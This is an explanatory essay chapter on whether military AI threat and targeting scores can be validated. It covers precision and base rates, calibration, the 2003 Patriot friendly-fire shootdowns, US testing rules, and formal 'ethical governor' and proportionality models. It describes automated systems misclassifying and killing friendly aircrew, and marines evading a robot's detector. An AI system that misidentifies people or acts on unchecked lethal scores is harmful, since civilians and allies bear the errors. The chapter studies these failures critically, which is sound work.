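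## Whether a threat score can be shown to be right

Before relying on the truck's score of 0.9, a commander might ask the manufacturer whether anyone has validated the software. "Yes" could be an answer to any of these questions:

- Does the software recognise objects correctly? Engineers can show it pictures of trucks whose loads they know, and count its mistakes.
- Do its probabilities match observed frequencies? If a hundred trucks score 0.9, about ninety should turn out to carry launchers.
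- Do its recommendations match what ought to be done?

Inspecting a truck can show whether the software identified its cargo correctly, but not whether the software was right to recommend an attack. Experts on proportionality disagree widely about the right answers. A manufacturer can count how often the software agrees with a panel of officers, but the panel may be wrong. Even if the software correctly identifies a rocket launcher on the truck, destroying the launcher beside two houses full of people may be wrong if its rockets won't arrive until tomorrow.

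### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 belong to an armed group. A program scores everyone and flags those above a threshold. It correctly classifies 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of non-members. It flags 27,000 members and misses 3,000, but it also flags 97,000 of the 970,000 non-members. Only 22 per cent of the 124,000 people it flags are members.

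That 22 per cent is the program's precision, the share of flagged people who are members. Soldiers use "precision" differently. As RUSI points out, a precision bomb is likely to hit its intended target, but that doesn't mean the strike discriminates between combatants and civilians.

The precision is low because non-members outnumber members by about 32 to 1, so even a modest error rate among non-members produces many false alarms. Statisticians call the share of members in the population the base rate. The table compares this program with one that has fewer false alarms and one that flags nobody.

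| | Members flagged | Members missed | Non-members flagged | Precision | Right about everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of non-members flagged | 27,000 | 3,000 | 97,000 | 22% | 90% |
| 1% of non-members flagged | 27,000 | 3,000 | 9,700 | 74% | 98.7% |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | None | 97% |

The program that flags nobody classifies more people correctly than the program in the top row. When members are rare, the share of people a program classifies correctly is a very poor measure of how well it finds members.

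Suppose an army checks a random sample of the people its program has flagged and finds that 90 per cent are members, as officers said of Lavender. This is a claim about precision, and it is much stronger than a claim to be right about 90 per cent of non-members. To find 27,000 members in the invented territory with that precision, the program could wrongly flag only 3,000 people, or about 0.3 per cent of non-members. "90 per cent accurate" could therefore describe a list on which one person in ten is there by mistake, or one on which nearly four in five are.

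Even the stronger claim does not cover how many members the program missed, because the sample contains only people the program flagged. The claim also holds only for the threshold in use when the sample was taken. Suppose the program has already found 27,000 of the 30,000 members, and a commander lowers the threshold to get 10,000 more names. At most 3,000 of the new names, or 30 per cent, can be members, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to them.

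RUSI recommends corroborating an identification with other intelligence unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent, and preferably even then. For example, suppose a second check also passes 90 per cent of members and 10 per cent of non-members. Applying it to the first program's list would cut the false alarms from 97,000 to 9,700 and raise precision to 71 per cent, but it would also miss 2,700 members. This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If a man carries a phone that used to belong to a militant, a second program that reads the same phone's location will probably repeat the error.

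### Probabilities that match the facts

A score is calibrated if what it predicts is true as often as the score implies. About 90 per cent of trucks that score 0.9 should carry launchers, and about 30 per cent of those that score 0.3. Calibration alone isn't enough, because in the invented territory a program that gave every person a score of 0.03 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding anyone.

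A calibrated score can also become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose half the trucks in the manufacturer's test pictures carried launchers, as did nine in ten of those that scored 0.9. A score of 0.9 then raised the odds of a launcher from even to 9 to 1, multiplying them by nine. Around the village, only one truck in ten carries a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 9 and the same score raises them only to even. Only half the local trucks that score 0.9 therefore carry launchers, even though the software's image recognition is as good as before. An analyst who knew the local share of trucks with launchers could correct the score, but that share may be very hard to find out during a war.

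In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in pictures taken from one angle. On pictures another sensor took from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 per cent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who has to decide how far to trust a score is worse off with such a program than with one that is wrong and unsure.

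Scores for intent are harder still to calibrate. Once a ship has shot down a fighter, nobody can find out whether the pilot would have attacked. If the ship holds fire and the fighter turns away, the pilot may never have meant to attack, or may have lost his nerve. Researchers can calibrate the score on recorded cases in which the defender did nothing, but these are likely to be the ones that looked least threatening.

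### Finding out whom a strike killed

Ground truth means independently established facts used to check a system's outputs. Engineers supply it in a laboratory, but after an air strike someone has to find it, often in enemy-held territory.

RUSI says analysts should assess whether a strike hit its target and what else it damaged, then feed the results back into the models. Without this feedback, a model repeats its errors and may get worse through drift, as conditions change from those in its training data. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli army was learning from its strikes in Gaza in this way, and notes +972's report that the army had dropped damage assessments for junior militants. It adds that deaths from particular strikes were fairly easy to verify from journalists, the health ministry and the army's own surveillance. Even if so, a man's death at a certain address doesn't prove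 that he was a militant. Checking the score would require evidence about him that didn't come from the program that flagged him.

An army that lacks evidence of who it killed may count the dead as enemies. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence showed afterwards that they were innocent. The US government later denied using such a rule. A rule like this would inflate a system's recorded precision. Suppose an army kills 100 men, of whom 60 were fighters, and investigators find that ten of the other 40 were not. If the army lists the remaining 30 as fighters, it will record a precision of 90 per cent when the true figure is 60.

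If the army then trained the program on those records, the 30 men would become examples of what a fighter looks like. This gives some support to Downey's argument in *The alibi of AI* (2025) that targeting software presents patterns from past data as future threats and so supplies a pretext for violence. He also argues that when humans intervened in Gaza, they seem to have expanded the category of "target" more than they questioned it. His evidence on this comes largely from Abraham's reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm what the officers said.

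Strike records also contain nothing about people the program did not flag. An army may learn that it missed a member when he fires a rocket, but it will seldom learn about members who stay at home. So although it can estimate precision from a good sample of flagged people, the number of missed members remains largely a guess.

### Other places, other weather and opponents who adapt

Software that recognises targets in pictures usually does worse when the pictures differ from those it was trained on. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts in an American army corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer software is probably better, but average accuracy measured at a test site in mild weather may not hold where an army fights.

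A program can also give a high score for a bad reason. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which software on a submarine cannot classify a boat as civilian or military. A heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected the result, shows that the harpoon on a fishing boat has raised the "military" score. The operator can then discount the harpoon. This is a design study by researchers at the German sensor company HENSOLDT and the Fraunhofer research institute, not a trial at sea. It shows why testers should check what a score depends on as well as how often it is right. If no boat in the test pictures had a harpoon, the software could pass the test and still give a whaling boat too high a "military" score.

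Opponents may also deliberately try to defeat the software. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes on military technology, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how engineers spent several days training a robot's detector on marines walking about. They then invited eight marines to try to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they moved, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would surely have noticed them, but the detector missed them because it had learned what marines looked like when walking.

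Scores based on behaviour have the same weakness. Once fighters hear that changing phones raises their rating, they can stop doing it, but a family that doesn't know about the program will keep sharing one phone between four people. The score may then fall for fighters and stay high for civilians. If an army publishes enough about its tests for outsiders to judge them, it may also tell the enemy what to avoid. This is a fair reason for some secrecy, although an independent inspector with security clearance could still see the results.

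### Simulated air raids

Air-defence researchers simulate attacks because real ones are scarce. In *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, Truter (2016) reported that the published literature had no general framework for evaluating systems that score aerial threats and assign weapons to them, although many such systems were already in use. His thesis, written at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, presents a framework that places defended assets and weapons in a hypothetical landscape, sends simulated aircraft against them, and runs the scoring and weapon-assignment software on the resulting attack.

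Truter assesses performance under four headings: survivability, economy, engagement effectiveness and adaptability. Researchers can examine a single simulated raid in detail, run many in batches, or let the officers who would use the system try a prototype. His simulations exposed limitations in the scoring software, and he proposed a new way of combining its threat values. Simulation is useful here because finding such faults on a computer does much less harm than finding them in a war.

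In a simulation, the researchers know every aircraft's purpose because they programmed it. But the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. If they program attackers to approach in ways that score as threatening, the scoring rules will perform well. And if every aircraft is an attacker, as in the simulation by Starý and colleagues, the researchers learn nothing about false alarms.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

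During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a computerised air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and can fire automatically or with an operator's approval.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that they had followed their rules of engagement and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

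The board found several contributing factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew had trained more to recognise generic threats than to identify false alarms. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for another identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

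On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had targeted him, and nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles. In 30 days Patriot had engaged nine of them, while coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties. The board found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks. The identification equipment had also performed poorly in earlier exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

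The base rate was low here too, with nine real missiles against 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had assessed each sortie once and mistaken only one in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms. The actual rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties was far lower, but friendly aircraft were still the targets in two of these eleven engagements. Tests in which most of the objects in the sky are missiles would give little warning of this, because the system would have few chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile. The broad criteria that the British board criticised might even have done well in such tests, because they miss fewer missiles.

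### Weapons reviews and American testing rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't prescribe any tests, and states need not publish the results of their reviews. It is disputed whether the article covers software that only recommends targets.

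According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires testers to show that a covered weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the engagement or return control to an operator for a decision. If machine learning changes how the system operates, testers must evaluate it again. For software that keeps learning in the field, that could mean retesting after every update.

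Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this for "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver or change to the directive, and to submit a yearly report until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

These rules address several of the problems described above, particularly opponents who adapt. But they don't set an acceptable precision or false alarm rate, so whether a system "works as expected" depends on the standard someone chose for it. The rules also apply only to weapons, so they seem to leave out a program that only ranks people for an analyst. And outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies them. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular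 weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

The rules and the institutions behind them have changed quickly. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the 90-day update of the directive and requires a yearly review to keep up with AI. The testing requirements above are those in force before that update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American personnel, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. His question about recommendations matters because the existing directive appears not to cover them. A Senate panel has since approved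 its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were meant to identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Without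 monitoring, nobody would notice if a score drifted. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300.

The Pentagon has also sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memorandum described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials are generally to complete legal reviews within ten days and to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions. They are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reusing earlier results is sensible when two bases are alike, and slow approval has its own dangers if drones are already attacking. But the same radar and software could produce many more false alarms beside a busy civilian airport than at a desert range, so officials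 would need to treat the surrounding air traffic as part of the "use".

Another plan uses combat as evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on a letter of 19 October from the officials in charge of Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. They wrote that they would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand. Combat is realistic and includes opponents who adapt, and it will show quite reliably whether a drone reaches its target and explodes. But to learn whether the target was the right one, somebody would have to investigate each strike, or at least a random sample, and count the mistakes against the system.

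## Systems designed to apply moral and legal rules

A program can recognise rocket launchers accurately without containing any rule about when it is right to destroy one. Some researchers have therefore tried to write moral and legal rules into the software. In some designs the software can only stop an attack, and in others it also chooses one. All the designs need numbers or categories that people must supply first, and many of the hardest judgements are hidden in those inputs.

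### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype of an "ethical governor", with funding from the US Army's research office. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through five questions:

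1. Has someone authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need?
2. Is the software sure enough that the target is an enemy? People set this threshold before the mission.
3. Would the attack break any prohibition? A single one is enough to stop it.
4. Does any obligation require the attack? If not, the robot holds its fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
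5. Is there a way to attack that keeps the harm within an acceptable limit? If so, the robot may attack in that way.

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the obligations come from the orders for the mission. Each is a short logical formula with an explanation in plain English, so an operator can find out why the governor blocked an attack. One formula forbids an attack if the software has recognised the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. If the robot may not fire because an enemy has surrendered or been wounded, it tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

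The fourth question makes holding fire the default. This is a real safeguard, but broadly written obligations weaken it. One obligation in the prototype, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", would cover almost any convoy the software recognised.

The governor answers the fifth question by estimating the damage to buildings and the number of deaths for different weapons and release points, then looking up the result in a table. The table sets the greatest collateral damage allowed for each grade of military importance, from 1 to 5: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. Arkin and his colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. As written, though, the table has no upper limit at grade 5, so no amount of civilian harm could make an attack on a grade 5 target disproportionate.

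The search also stops too early. It begins with the most effective weapon and moves to a less effective one only if the harm is above the limit. If the first weapon would kill one civilian and the table allows that, the program never checks whether a smaller weapon would kill none. The law requires attackers to keep civilian harm as low as feasible, so this is a flaw in the published algorithm, although a programmer could easily correct it.

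### A cemetery and a taxi

Arkin and his colleagues described two simulated missions in detail. In both, they set the drone to attack any enemy it recognised, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack. The governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack. Many people would agree with that result, but the formula refers only to the place, not to the mourning or to any relatives who might be standing among the soldiers. If the soldiers had buried their friend in an ordinary field, that prohibition would not have applied.

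In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi parked nearby. No prohibition covers the convoy itself, and the obligation to attack convoys applies. The governor rejects every release point that would damage the hospital or the flats, then finds one that would damage neither. It allows the attack from there, though the attack might kill the people in the taxi.

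These demonstrations show that the software can apply the rules it contains. They provide little evidence about whether it would recognise soldiers, hospitals or taxis in a real war, because the simulation supplied that information. Arkin and his colleagues describe accurate target recognition as a major assumption of their research. They also had to supply the landmarks, the obligations, the importance of the target, the effects of the weapons and the table of acceptable damage.

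For the truck beside two houses, the governor would accept the score of 0.9 because it exceeds the threshold of 0.8. It would detect no hospital or shrine nearby, and an order to attack launchers would satisfy the fourth question. If a headquarters had graded launchers 3 that morning, the table would allow medium damage, which might well include 1.8 expected deaths. The procedure includes no check on whether the launcher currently has any rockets. A programmer could add one, but only if someone had thought of the problem beforehand.

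It isn't clear that any armed force has used the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback", and that only the Defense Department could say whether it meant to use his project.

### Legal tests written as formulas

Arkin's table gives the answer to the proportionality question but no formula for reaching it. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, try to write out the comparison. They start from NATO's targeting procedure, identify where a commander must apply a legal test, and assign each test to a separate module. A commander could then delegate one test to the software and keep the others. In their view, commanders remain legally responsible for the attack whether or not they delegate a test.

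The system has two halves. The first lists the possible attacks, removes those aimed at legally protected people or objects, predicts the effects of each remaining attack, and rates them for military advantage and civilian welfare. This half may use machine learning. The second half applies the tests in the table. Zurek and colleagues want the tests written as explicit logic, so that a reviewer can see which ones an attack passed or failed.

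| Test | What an attack must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Choice between targets | No other target offers the same advantage with less civilian harm |
| Proportionality | Expected harm divided by expected advantage is no greater than a number, p |
| Minimisation | It has the best ratio of advantage to harm of all the options |
| Commander's goals | It reaches the minimum the commander set for each goal |
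| Treaties | It uses no forbidden weapon or method |

The program takes the attacks that pass all five tests and ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, it makes no attack. It can repeat the procedure when new information arrives.

The number p plays the same role as the coefficient k in the formula H ≤ k × A, and Zurek and colleagues do not propose a value for it. The version of the test in the table comes from an earlier paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. The formula printed in 2023 seems to be the wrong way round, because it makes an attack less likely to pass as its military advantage increases. This is presumably a slip, but a system programmed with that formula would reject attacks because their military advantage was too high.

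The minimisation test can also misfire. Suppose the system has three options, with advantage measured in invented points:

| Option | Advantage | Expected deaths | Advantage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the truck beside the houses | 10 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Attack it later on an empty road | 8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Attack a small supply dump in open country | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The test sensibly ranks waiting above the other of the first two options. But the third option, the supply dump, has the best ratio, so it is the only one to pass. If the commander also requires an advantage of at least 5, the supply dump fails that requirement and no option is left. Comparing only different ways of attacking the same target would solve this problem. The mistake leads to restraint in this example, but only because of how the arithmetic happens to work out, not because the test has identified a reason to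 spare anyone.

Someone must also choose how unlikely an outcome has to be before the model leaves it out. The model multiplies the harm in each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, but it includes only outcomes with a "reasonable chance" of occurring. If the limit is 5 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance that an explosion on the truck would kill 30 people, the program leaves out 1.2 expected deaths. Commanders also have to disregard remote possibilities, or they could never decide anything, but whoever sets the limit is deciding how much weight to give to rare disasters.

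Zurek and colleagues call rating the outcomes the key technical and moral challenge. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. It is much less clear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art than a hotel with civilians inside. The ratings could come from a formula or from software trained on ratings that people have given. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether such indirect influence counts as human control.

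They also assume that the system can list the available attacks and tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of such a formal model. An experiment can check that the software applies its formulas consistently, but it can't determine the right value of p.

Some of the people who build these models have doubts about them. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting model that compares harm with advantage in decision-support systems. Woodcock, a lawyer, has also argued that software that recommends proportionality decisions is unfit for that purpose. The two positions are compatible because writing out a formula can help reveal what it leaves out.

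### Leaving the larger questions to people

A designer can avoid some of these problems by giving the software less to decide. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a "safety switch" that keeps a weapon locked until the target's characteristics match a rule for releasing it. Musandu assumes that people have already established military necessity. People also judge whether the operation as a whole is proportionate, and the weapon only selects a response to the particular target. Musandu objects to letting a weapon decide military necessity because it would in effect be making military decisions for its own benefit. This overstates the danger, since a program can apply a poor rule about necessity without having any interests, but the proposal does leave the decision to people.

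The switch uses what Musandu calls a codified key, a time-stamped record of what the sensors have found. It includes whether the target seems hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, what it is doing, and what else is nearby. The weapon makes a new key every time it senses the target, and the key activates one of a list of rules. One rule forbids an attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Another requires the weapon to keep tracking a target that surrenders but forbids attacking it. If a key activates two rules at once, the system treats this as a clash, cancels any action it has not yet carried out, and waits for another key. It would therefore delay an attack on a man who looked both hostile and ready to surrender, at least until the next key.

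Some of the rules are less cautious. One lets the weapon return fire against an attacker "or their supporting structures", and if the attacker is firing from beside two houses, the weapon might classify the houses as supporting structures. Rule 9, which Musandu calls the "Gotcha" rule, lets a weapon attack after it has learned by observation that a target is hostile. Elsewhere, Musandu would allow unsupervised learning to restrain attacks but not to start them, which is hard to reconcile with the Gotcha rule unless people have supervised the learning. So the safety switch may leave people less say than the governor does in deciding who is an enemy, although it leaves them more say on necessity and overall proportionality.

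Musandu also objects that the governor can only check for a finite list of situations and cannot learn. He argues that it probably has too few constraints for the variety of real situations, so it might "choke" the weapon and block lawful attacks, and that the extra check takes time in which the enemy can act. These objections are serious for a weapon defending a ship but matter less for a drone above a village, where the attacker often has time to wait.

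In *Weapons of Automated Destruction and the Moral Duty to Protect Warfighters*, Burgoon (2018) proposes that the commander set the limits on proportionality before deployment and that the weapon fire only when the probability that it faces an enemy is high enough. Intelligence reports would supply the share of civilians in the area. In his example, the software correctly identifies 90 per cent of enemies and 99 per cent of civilians. If one person in ten is a civilian, about 99.9 per cent of the people it classifies as enemies are enemies. If nine in ten are civilians, the figure falls to about 91 per cent. A weapon with a threshold of 95 per cent would therefore fire in the first area but not in the second, even if the sensor readings were the same.

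This is better than a fixed score, as long as someone knows how many civilians have stayed. But Burgoon treats the acceptable chance of mistaking a civilian for an enemy as central to proportionality, when it is a matter of distinction. A commander could identify the target correctly and still badly misjudge the harm to people nearby.

### Weights taken from a simulation

When a system adds several considerations together, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) try to calculate these weights automatically in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They imagine a commander using a computer to simulate far more situations than people could judge one by one. People would design the ethical measures beforehand and choose between a few options afterwards, but the software would have to set the weights itself during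 the simulations.

One example compares two scenarios in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. Each scenario has an average score for force protection, which represents military advantage, and another for proportionality, where a higher score means an attack is easier to justify. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. The scores come from 1,200 random samples used in place of a combat simulation, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about any weapon.

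The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Akay and colleagues try three ways of finding the weights.

| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the variation between the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

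The first and third methods favour using the weapon in scenario 1, and the second favours scenario 2. If w is the weight of force protection, the two scenarios tie when 15w + 4(1 − w) = 8w + 10(1 − w), which gives w = 6/13, or about 0.46. Scenario 1 scores higher than scenario 2 when w is above this value and lower when w is below it. The first method uses a weight of 0.54, which is not far above the tie point.

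The weights come from the variance of the scores, which measures how much they differ between simulated situations. For force protection, the variance is 7.0 in scenario 1 and 2.5 in scenario 2, so scenario 1 contributes 74 per cent of the total. For proportionality, the variances are 1.0 and 4.0, so scenario 1 contributes 20 per cent. The first method calculates the entropy of each pair of shares, which is higher when they divide the total more evenly, and gives more weight to the measure with the higher entropy. Force protection gets more weight because 74 and 26 are closer to an even split than 20 and 80. How evenly the variance is split between scenarios has no obvious connection with how much soldiers' safety matters compared with the lives of civilians.

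Akay and colleagues justify using variation to set weights by saying that a measure which hardly changes does not help to choose between options. They argue that casualties should therefore get less weight if they remain high in every scenario. That makes some sense for choosing between equally deadly scenarios, but not for deciding whether to attack at all, because a high death toll in every scenario may be the best reason not to.

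The printed entropy formula does not follow this principle. It compares the variances only within each measure, so the weights depend on how evenly the variances are divided, not on how large they are. If the casualty score varied only slightly, but by the same amount in both scenarios, the shares would be 50 and 50 and casualties would get the maximum weight the formula can give. The calculation of the weights also leaves out the average death toll.

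In the second method, an expert estimates beforehand how the variance will divide between the scenarios, and a measure gets more weight the further the simulation departs from that estimate. The expert guessed 70 and 30 for force protection, close to the simulated 74 and 26. For proportionality the expert guessed 10 and 90, and the simulation gave 20 and 80. This larger difference gives proportionality a weight of 0.93. If the expert had guessed 20 and 80, proportionality would have got no weight, so an expert who understood it better could have removed it from the decision.

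Akay and colleagues acknowledge that their weights differ from what a person would call importance. They assume the decision-maker has already built importance into the scores by approving each measure and its range. They also assume that scores run from 0 to 1, but their example uses scores as high as 15, so it is hard to tell what importance its ranges express. Such weights might do little harm if they were used to search for test cases and a commander made the final choice. But Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous system could use the same method to decide "whether to fire at a target or not", in which case nobody would look at the options before the weapon acted.

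### ASIMOV and In the Moment

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, has paid for work on measuring how well machines handle ethical problems. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, its ASIMOV programme is meant to lay the foundation for a benchmark, a standard test for assessing future autonomous systems. The programme does not set out to write laws for robots. Researchers are to build software that generates many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty.

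In its call for proposals for the ASIMOV programme, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down into parts, work out how to evaluate a system against them, and quantify the results. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency chose seven organisations. They include a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, described in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Akay and colleagues also work at the University of New South Wales and acknowledge Pentagon funding, but they do not mention ASIMOV.

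Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme and compares its aim to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale for how close a technology is to practical use. The comparison is limited because experts disagree about the right answers to hard ethical scenarios, whereas engineers can usually agree on whether a pump works.

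As publicly described, ASIMOV partly avoids this by measuring "military operational values", the principles and qualities that guide soldiers in operations. A key part is adherence to the commander's intent. An army does need to know whether a machine will do what its commander meant. But if a commander intends to accept 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant, a machine that faithfully follows that intent could score well on that part of the test. The other parts might lower its score, depending on the benchmark's details.

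More is public about ASIMOV's aims than about its results. *REBAR* (2026), short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, is a DARPA-funded benchmark. Its title closely matches ASIMOV's purpose, but its acknowledgement of DARPA does not name the programme.

DARPA's other programme, In the Moment, began in 2022 and has concentrated on medical triage, deciding whom to treat first when many people are wounded. Because experts may not agree on the answer, the programme set out to measure how closely a system's choices match those of a trusted human decision-maker. Its researchers have published triage scenarios labelled with attributes that might guide a decision, such as fairness. Using a human benchmark in this way for targeting would require choosing which person the system should match. A system matched to an officer who would permit 50 deaths at the headquarters in the proportionality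 experiment would behave very differently from one matched to an officer who would permit 500.

Benchmarks can be useful without settling what is right. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, argues that benchmarks can reveal a model's tendencies before anyone deploys it and help to train its operators, but cannot resolve questions of moral responsibility, lawful action or human dignity. If a model repeatedly chooses to bomb a hospital in a test, that is a good reason not to use it. A high score is weaker evidence in a model's favour, since it covers only the scenarios in the test and the answers that the test's designers preferred.

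### Veto, factor or decision

The same rule can have very different effects depending on how the system uses it. A rule used as a veto can stop an attack but cannot start one. A rule used as a factor adds to or subtracts from a total. A rule used as the decision itself determines whether the weapon fires. The table shows these differences using the scores that Akay and colleagues use and an invented minimum of 5.

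| Use of the rule | Scenario 1 (force protection 15, proportionality 4) | Scenario 2 (force protection 8, proportionality 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: proportionality must be at least 5 | Barred | Not barred, but someone still has to decide |
| Factor: weights of 0.54 and 0.46 | 9.94, ranked first | 8.92, ranked second |
| Decision: use the weapon if both scores are at least 5 | Not used | Used, with no further judgement |

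With the veto, no amount of force protection can make scenario 1 acceptable. In the weighted sum, each extra point of force protection offsets the loss of about 1.2 points of proportionality, so scenario 1 comes first despite its low proportionality score. A sum suits considerations that people would trade against each other, such as fuel and time, but surrender should stop an attack however valuable the target is. Proportionality is harder to classify because the law requires weighing harm against military advantage but also forbids the attack once the harm is excessive. A sensible design might make that comparison first and then apply a veto if the harm is excessive.

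A veto that is too weak lets through attacks that would have gone ahead without it, so it does no extra harm unless people trust it and become less careful. One that is too strict blocks lawful attacks, and people can die as a result when the target is a missile about to hit a ship. Someone can also switch the veto off, because the governor marks each constraint as active or inactive. Its designers wanted any change to the constraints that come from the laws of war to require two people's permission, but the rules for a particular mission are stored separately without that protection.

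If a system decides only by rules, the rules must cover every relevant fact, because the system ignores anything they leave out. Researchers disagree about such systems partly because they have different kinds of war in mind. Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, argues that three methods of compliance would let autonomous weapons respect proportionality well enough to do most of the key tasks in conventional warfare. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, is more doubtful and sees three obstacles to following the laws of war as rules: the rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. All three obstacles are easier to manage in a tank battle in an empty desert than on a street where fighters and families live side by side.

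Most of the designs combine these uses. The ethical governor vetoes prohibited attacks, but it also selects how to attack, and no person then has to approve the shot. The model of Zurek and colleagues removes unlawful options and ranks the rest, so if an autonomous weapon acted on the top-ranked option, the software would be making the decision. Musandu's switch has rules that block an attack and rules that start one. If an attack is merely not forbidden, the weapon invites a human operator to carry it out.

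## Whether moral judgement can be put into a machine

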